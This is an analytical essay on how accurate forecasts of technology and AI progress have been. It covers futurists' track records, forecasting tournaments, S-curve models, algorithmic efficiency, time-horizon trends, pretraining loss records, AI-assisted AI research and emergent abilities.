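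Two people who reviewed futurists' track records in 2022 came to opposite conclusions. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) had the research firm Arb collect predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, so their fame didn't depend on having been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and found hundreds of predictions, which its contractors scored for accuracy and difficulty. Among predictions for thirty or more years ahead, Asimov and Clarke each got about half right and Heinlein about 35 percent. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often detailed and far from obvious at the time. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that nobody would invent time travel.

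Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one he could score did badly. Patrick Dixon got 10 percent right, Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and Michio Kaku 3 percent. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luu disagrees with Karnofsky and thinks the poor record also counts against current attempts to predict the distant future.

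Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy differ partly because people score his predictions differently. His admirers say that 86 percent were right, but Luu got 7 percent when he checked the list of predictions behind that claim. Volunteers who assessed Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 found them about evenly divided between right and wrong. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (Armstrong, 2020) repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019, and the assessors judged more than half of them strongly wrong. The twenty-year forecasts therefore did considerably worse than the ten-year ones, and this comparison is the most useful because the forecaster and the scoring method were roughly the same.

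Neither Karnofsky nor Luu had a baseline for judging the scores. Whether half right is a good result depends on how surprising the predictions were. Karnofsky thinks forecasts of AI deserve more trust than the science-fiction writers' remarks, because people have put much more work into them. That's plausible, but Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of work by a research institute and did no better than Asimov.

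Luu's account of the errors is more helpful than his percentages because it deals with trend extrapolation itself. Kurzweil assumed exponential or faster growth in almost every field. In 2001 he wrote that human lifespan was increasing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be increasing by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, life expectancy was rising by 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which can't continue indefinitely. Luu thinks a simple plot of life expectancy would have suggested a steady or slowing rise. Kurzweil's mistake here was to rely on a general theory about trends instead of extrapolating the life expectancy data.

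Luu makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's forecast that computer chip performance would grow faster than exponentially. Engineers at the time widely expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the same speed gains, and Luu recalls that undergraduate courses taught this. The engineers knew why performance had risen, so they had some idea of when the trend would change. The forecasters Luu rates highly, including Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives in the 1990s, knew their subject in detail and examined their own errors. Luu chose these examples from memory because he already thought they had done well, so they show what good forecasting can look like but are weak evidence of how common it is.

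### Forecasts of AI

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor reputation. *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collects 95 dated predictions, the earliest from the 1950s. More than a third placed human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. All the failed predictions had been too early, because a prediction that is too late can't be proven wrong until human-level AI exists. Most of the predictors were giving an opinion, and few had a measured trend to extrapolate.

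Forecasts scored since 2021 are better evidence about method, because they name a test, a date and usually a range of probabilities. Unlike earlier forecasts, they mostly underestimated progress. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes forecasts of four test scores that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in August 2021 from professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. They were paid under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. They predicted that by June 2022 the best model would score 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, up from about 7 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the actual score was 50.3 percent, and that many of the forecasters had thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57.1 percent and the best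 model scored 67.5 percent. Progress was slower than they expected on only one of the four tests, which measured robustness to unusual inputs.

Steinhardt had thought the forecasters were too optimistic. For the second round he published his own predictions, which *AI forecasting two years in* compares with those of other groups. This time he did well. According to Grey and Segerie, the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, meaning that he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower MATH score. The professional forecasters underestimated progress again. One bad surprise was evidently enough for Steinhardt to correct his forecasts, although two results are too few to rule out luck.

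The largest comparison of experts with skilled general forecasters is a tournament held in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four AI questions, the experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

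The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was. These forecasters didn't consistently underestimate technological progress, so a general rule such as "expect things to take longer" would have improved some of their answers and worsened others.

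By 2025, forecasts of AI test scores had become much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluates the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey about that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Measure | Date of outcome | Median forecast | Outcome |
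|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams) | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI developers | end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
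| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |

Few of the errors on tests were large, and one was an overestimate of progress. On Cybench, Epoch AI's reading of the forecasters' explanations suggests that some erred by focusing on the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend. An outdated starting figure in the survey partly explains the error on revenue. But even threefold growth, the top of the usual estimates, would have raised revenue from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion to only $19.2 billion. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how fast its revenue would grow and overestimated public concern about it.

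Forecasters who expect advanced AI soon and those who expect it later did about equally well on these questions, so a good record over one year doesn't yet show which group is right about the next fifteen years.

Another set of one-year predictions comes from the State of AI Report, an annual survey run by investors, which grades its own predictions. It scores 63 percent on research but 38 percent on geopolitics, and says that its misses were more often too early than wrong about direction. For instance, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than a billion dollars training a single model. It graded this as wrong a year later, but the prediction subsequently came true. The investors have an obvious interest in judging their own misses generously, though their explanation seems fair here.

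In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. This weakens the case for letting experts' sense of coming surprises override the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the result partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. All of the questions also resolved within about three years.

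Forecasters looking decades ahead have mostly expected too much too soon, while those predicting AI test results since 2021 have more often expected too little. A forecaster can't correct for both errors at once, and has no good way yet to tell which correction applies to a date in the 2040s. Skill at short range may not help, because the institute found practically no relationship between how accurate the tournament's participants had been on the questions already settled and their estimates of various risks to humanity up to 2100. The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

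## What changes of method have done to AI trend lines

Physicists rebuilt particle accelerators on new principles several times, and performance stayed on the same exponential trend. Jet propulsion, by contrast, raised the yearly gain in the land speed record from 1.8 miles an hour to 164. AI developers have also changed methods, adopting deep neural networks after 2012, the transformer after 2017, and large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning from 2024. Researchers measured AI progress throughout, so their measurements are the most direct evidence of how a change of method affects an AI forecast.

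### How successive S-curves can make a straight line

Progress with a single method often follows an S-curve. The standard formula is the logistic function:

*y* = *K* / (1 + e<sup>−*g*(*t* − *m*)</sup>)

Here *K* is the ceiling, *g* sets how fast the curve rises, and *m* is the inflection point, the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth starts to slow. Long before *m*, the curve is almost exponential, so early measurements are of very little use for estimating the ceiling. If *g* is 1 per year, a curve with twice the ceiling and an inflection point eight months later looks almost the same at first.

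Suppose engineers develop four methods in turn, with ceilings of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and inflection points in years 0, 5, 10 and 15. If *g* is 1 for all of them, their contributions add up as follows:

| Year | Total from four methods | Total if a fifth follows on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 68 | 68 |
| 15 | 610 | 677 |
| 20 | 1,104 | 6,104 |
| 25 | 1,111 | 11,044 |

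Up to year 15, the total grows about tenfold every five years, and the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Later growth depends on whether there is a fifth method. But in year 15 the totals with and without one differ by only 11 percent, which could easily be mistaken for measurement error. A forecaster would have to look at the separate methods to find out whether a successor was coming.

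The line is straight only because each ceiling is ten times the last and the methods arrive at regular intervals. Real industries have some tendency to behave this way, since money and people move to alternatives when the current method disappoints. But new methods can stop arriving. According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record reflects three or four generations of engines. It has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since the last generation reached its limit, because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

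### Kurzweil's five generations and Modis's reply

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast from a series of S-curves. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the calculations per second that a thousand dollars would buy from the early 1900s on. The plot covered five generations of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these, but the growth began before transistors existed. Kurzweil concluded that a sixth technology would take over when integrated circuits reached their limits. He also thought that growth was faster than exponential, because the doubling time had shortened from three years to one.

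The physicist Theodore Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth is logistic, and that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil often said that humanity was approaching the "knee" of the curve, where growth suddenly becomes explosive. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no knee, because it rises by the same proportion in every period, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the axes. He had argued in earlier work that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve, so new methods don't guarantee endless growth.

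Modis is right about the mathematics, but he can't date the slowdown without knowing the ceiling of the larger curve, which early data don't reveal. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting cheaper, but there is little sign of the ever-shorter doubling time. Genewein and colleagues put hardware improvement over six decades at a factor of 1.5 a year, which is a doubling about every twenty months. As with life expectancy, extending the plain trend would have worked better than Kurzweil's theory of why it should accelerate.

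### One large change or many small ones

Irregular discoveries average out only if there are many of them, so it matters how much of the progress in AI algorithms came from a few large ones.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the plausible range was 2 to 22 months. It also found that more computing power had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had, even counting the transformer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other colleagues, 2025) put many tests on one scale of capability and estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year, roughly twice the earlier estimate.

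Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations had produced these gains. They removed innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more computation the models then needed. The savings they measured accounted for only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023, so they also trained models of different sizes to see whether some innovations matter more at larger scales.

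Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They put the transformer's advantage at about 77 times for the amounts of computation that leading developers were using in 2017, and it kept growing with scale. Later refinements to the transformer gave about the same benefit at every size. In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain in efficiency of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

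A major change of method can leave a trend looking smooth. The transformer's advantage grew as developers trained larger models, so its benefits arrived over several years. Even a sudden 77-fold gain would equal only about four years of progress at a rate of threefold a year. AI Impacts counted a jump as a discontinuity only if it equaled at least ten years of progress.

The finding also weakens two assumptions behind long-range forecasts. One is that small discoveries will keep progress steady. The record for image recognition supports this, but a single invention seems to account for most of the progress in language models. The other is that algorithms and computing power contribute independently, as they do when a forecaster multiplies their annual growth factors. If much of the gain from an algorithm appears only when developers scale it up, a halt in spending would slow gains from both.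 A forecast that removed the growth factor for computing power but left the algorithmic one unchanged would then be too optimistic.

### Faster trends since 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to reason at length, with a program that checks their answers and rewards the correct ones.

Progress on two widely used measures sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, rose 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October. April is five months before o1-preview came out, so either the dating is rough or reasoning models were not the whole cause.

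The change looked larger after METR revised its tests. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the revision, reports that the horizon has doubled about every three and a half months for recent models, half the original seven months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold, and going from one-hour to forty-hour tasks would take about a year and a half instead of three years.

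Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models described those three best, with a single jump when reasoning models appeared and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

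The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though its record before reasoning models covers only about a year. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. Progress may have been slower in work without clear right answers.

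Epoch's index and METR's time horizon both show an acceleration in 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence of faster progress if they share a flaw. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they could, because people choose tests partly to suit the models of the day. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) independently recalculated METR's growth rate, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger human testers, which might bias the doubling time.

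The trend appears to have steepened, with a modest jump, when reasoning models arrived. Someone who extended the earlier trend in 2023 would have been right to expect steady progress but would have dated every later milestone too late.

### A sigmoid fitted too early

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models at that time had horizons of a little under two hours, so the fit implied that horizons would level off at between three and four hours.

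The sigmoid matched the data well, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But this comparison favours the sigmoid because it measures errors in minutes. An error of 10 percent is 12 minutes for a two-hour horizon and 0.1 minutes for a one-minute horizon. After squaring, the first error counts 14,400 times as much, so the result depends mostly on a few recent models. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which give a 10 percent error the same weight at any length. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential.

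Ge and colleagues made a better argument with a second model, which treats an AI system's ability as its base ability multiplied by its reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They proved that the product of several such curves, with inflection points at regular intervals, grows exponentially at first. It then loses part of its growth rate each time a component flattens, and stops growing when the last one does. In this model, exponential growth continues only if new components keep arriving. They put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. They did not claim to have established a plateau, and called continued exponential growth plausible.

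Later results quickly ruled out the simple sigmoid. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the newest model in the paper's data. For Claude Opus 4.6, released the same week as the paper, it estimated over ten hours, though with a very wide margin of error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates 26.7 hours for the leading models by September 2026, at a stricter success rate of 80 percent. That estimate is based on scores on Epoch's index, not direct measurement, but no plausible error would bring it down to four hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR updated its tests again in November and found some abilities still improving exponentially.

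An Astral Codex Ten post ranks the paper first among premature predictions that a trend would level off into a sigmoid. Next come official solar power forecasts, which predicted year after year that growth would level off, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stop falling. The post's preferred default is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. However, these examples are a selection of cases in which forecasters expected a trend to end too soon. Someone who extrapolated the airspeed record in the 1970s would have made the opposite mistake.

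The paper's two-part model is harder to dismiss because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. OpenAI's data also later showed that the model's account of the past was partly correct.

### The pretraining record of 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend show the decline becoming four to ten times as fast, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish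 news site Techkoll.

A factor of seven is hard to explain as ordinary progress speeding up. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, then under a simple scaling law, making the loss fall seven times faster would require ten-million-fold growth a year. More likely, the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

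gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation for the sudden change. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem and released a model, in about March 2026, that combined two years of accumulated research. It also had plenty of computing power waiting. On this account, the steep slope is a company catching up, and it should become gentler once the backlog is gone. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of text and changed how it divides text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

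Anthropic's figures suggest that OpenAI's catching up is not the whole explanation. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and the Chinese outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Counting unreleased models, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225 between April and November 2026, or about 0.043 a year, which is a little over twice as fast. The two companies used different text, so only the changes within each record are comparable.

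Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own index accelerated along with OpenAI's loss in 2026. The table uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, to show how loosely capability scores and loss have moved together.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
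| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Reasoning training raised the score by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a much better base model but scored lower than either reasoning model. METR researchers hypothesize that test scores also depend on how well a model uses additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that OpenAI's balance between this skill and base model quality has shifted over time.

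If they are right, OpenAI's record is a case of overlapping S-curves, in which pretraining stalled from 2023 to 2025 while reasoning training drove progress, and then pretraining improved again. This supports the paper's claim that base models had stalled, but not its assumption that they would stay that way. It is also not clear that the recovery needed a new paradigm. A forecaster who noticed in 2025 that pretraining had levelled off could not have safely assumed that it had reached its ceiling.

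### How AI research by AI bends a trend

Recursive self-improvement can also speed up progress without any new architecture or training method. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the remaining improvements are also harder to find.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expresses the balance between these effects as a ratio, which researchers estimate from past data:

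*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

In the simplest model, doubling research effort makes improvements come twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2<sup>(1/*r* − 1)</sup> times as long as the one before, so the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart only if *r* is exactly 1. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes twelve months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the line curves upwards. If *r* is 0.5, they take 24, 48 and 96 months, and the line flattens.

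Past data may make *r* look too high. Developers usually discover an algorithm and then use it in larger training runs, where it may give a bigger advantage, but they could not scale up with a fixed number of chips. Davidson illustrates the error with invented figures. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company tests the new algorithms at the scale it used in 2025, the gain might be only 2.5 times. Davidson thinks companies compare their algorithms every few months, which would keep the correction small, and wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

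METR looked for evidence of this feedback at Anthropic between August and October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It judged that AI might account for about 80 percent of it but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

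The same scores allow other readings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump, with no change of slope, at Mythos, a larger model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026. The unreleased models' scores rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well.

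*nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a more serious challenge. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have helped much, and Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have gained from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Against this explanation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, had already scored well above its predecessor in February 2025 with the same pretraining loss. But Anthropic may still have waited until later that year to use the method on a large scale. The next few years should help show which explanation is right, since a late start would steepen the trend once and leave it there, while strong feedback from coding agents would keep steepening it.

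In October 2026 Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at the company, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains. An interview is weaker evidence than measurements, but a company's experience could change within a few months.

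Records of everyday work also give reason for caution. Naam compares horizons estimated from test scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 percent success, the test-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the usual extrapolations implied. Some of the gap may exist because staff gave the models impossible tasks. Still, how much AI speeds up AI research depends more on its usefulness in real research than on its test scores.

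Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress shows why a forecaster who watched only computing power could miss such an acceleration. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Ho and colleagues had found that computing power contributed more than algorithms, but their data ended in 2023. The computation in a single training run is now a much poorer guide to what a model can do. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for producing training data.

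### The biological anchors forecast

The best-known attempt to forecast advanced AI from computing power ran into this problem. It was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

Cotra first used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. The estimates ranged from about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the computation a human brain performs while growing up, to about 10<sup>41</sup>, the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. For other comparisons, Cotra started from the size of the brain and estimated how much training a neural network of similar ability would need. Cotra then weighted the comparisons and projected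 how quickly hardware would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would grow. The median date at which someone could afford the training was about 2050.

In his reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount evolution needed is almost no guide to the amount engineers will need. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The roboticist Hans Moravec, he added, had used a similar biological comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Computers reached roughly the speed Moravec expected, but nobody knew how to make them think. Yudkowsky expected new methods to keep changing what a given amount of computation could achieve, and he expected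 AGI well before 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered that he used the report to set rough bounds, not to pick a year. If brute-force training with known methods would probably work by some date, a more efficient method could only bring that date forward. This is a fair defence against the claim that an unforeseen paradigm makes the forecast worthless, but it depends on known methods working with enough computation, which many sceptics deny.

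The forecast's growth assumptions were low compared with later estimates. Cotra assumed that the computation required for a given result would halve every two to three years, but Ho and colleagues later found a halving time of about eight months. Cotra also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years. Together, these assumptions make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year, whereas Genewein and colleagues' three factors give 11.25-fold. Closing a gap of ten orders of magnitude would take about 26 years at the first rate and under ten at the second. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040.

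Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's report underestimated how much new methods would reduce the computation needed for a given result. But researchers discovered the size of the error by measuring algorithmic efficiency, and putting the new rates into Cotra's calculation gives a date much closer to the ones Yudkowsky had in mind. The biological comparisons are harder to defend. The lowest and highest differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, which amounts to about sixteen years even at elevenfold growth a year.

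## Effects that a capability curve does not show

Cotra's forecast estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative system, and most of the debate about it was over the date. Even with an accurate date, we wouldn't know what the system could do or how the world would change. To get from computing power to consequences, a forecaster has to predict average performance from inputs, then specific abilities from average performance, then those abilities' effects on the world. Any of these predictions can be wrong even if the others are right.

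Average performance is the easiest to predict because forecasters have scaling laws for it. These laws can mislead, as OpenAI's nearly flat pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 showed. Even a forecaster who had known all those losses in advance would have had to guess which tasks the models would master.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One of their examples was three-digit addition by different sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, got under 1 percent of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80 percent, but pretraining loss fell smoothly as size increased. A developer can therefore predict that a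 larger model will be better on average, and justify paying for it on that basis, without knowing what useful or harmful things it will be able to do.

Jason Wei and colleagues collected many similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one test, a model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that it might need a different architecture because it reads text in only one direction. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model with the same one-way design, using about eight times as much computation, and it beat chance.

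Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and the scorer accepts an answer only if all ten are right. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of a correct answer = *p*<sup>10</sup>

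| Accuracy on each step | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps that must all be correct, a seemingly modest improvement from 80 to 95 percent accuracy on each step raises success on the whole task from about 11 percent to 60. A model with 50 percent accuracy on each step would probably fail every task in a test of a hundred, so the test would not distinguish it from a model that couldn't do the steps at all.

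Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give credit for partly correct answers, and the jumps in its scores became gradual improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by scoring them with a strict enough rule.

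This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter to users, because a calculation with nine correct steps out of ten is of little use to somebody who needs a correct one. To predict a jump, a forecaster would have to measure the steps separately and know how they combine, and the way they combine can change. For example, if a model that gets 80 percent of steps right learns to catch and correct half its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 90 percent and its success on ten steps rises from 11 to 35 percent. For a task such as proving a famous conjecture, forecasters can't measure the steps separately because nobody can list them beforehand.

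### Predicting an ability before it appears

Researchers have tried to predict new abilities before they appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on tasks they couldn't yet do, and used the results to estimate how large a model would need to be to do those tasks without the extra training. In some cases they could predict an ability in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The computation used for the largest models has grown at least fourfold a year, so the method gives at most a year's warning.

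In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published data on how scores for particular tasks change as models grow. They found a regular, predictable relationship in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. Combining many tests into one index gives a steadier trend, but the forecaster is then predicting average performance rather than performance on a particular task.

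People who use judgement as well as formulas have sometimes done better. Respondents to the survey about 2025 that Epoch AI analysed also forecast scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline. The best score when they answered was about 0.6. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 1.1, and the result was 1.13.

The participants did worse at predicting OpenAI's rating of how much its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median participant gave a 30 percent chance that the rating would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many had argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knows, that models would struggle to devise truly new threats. But they hadn't expected models to give non-experts meaningful help, which was enough for the higher rating.

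### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test of foresight, because an open problem has no known answer for a model to have learned. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many were resolved over time. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved within about six months in 2026. The previous record for a year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. Extrapolating that 34-year rate would have given at most half a problem in six months.

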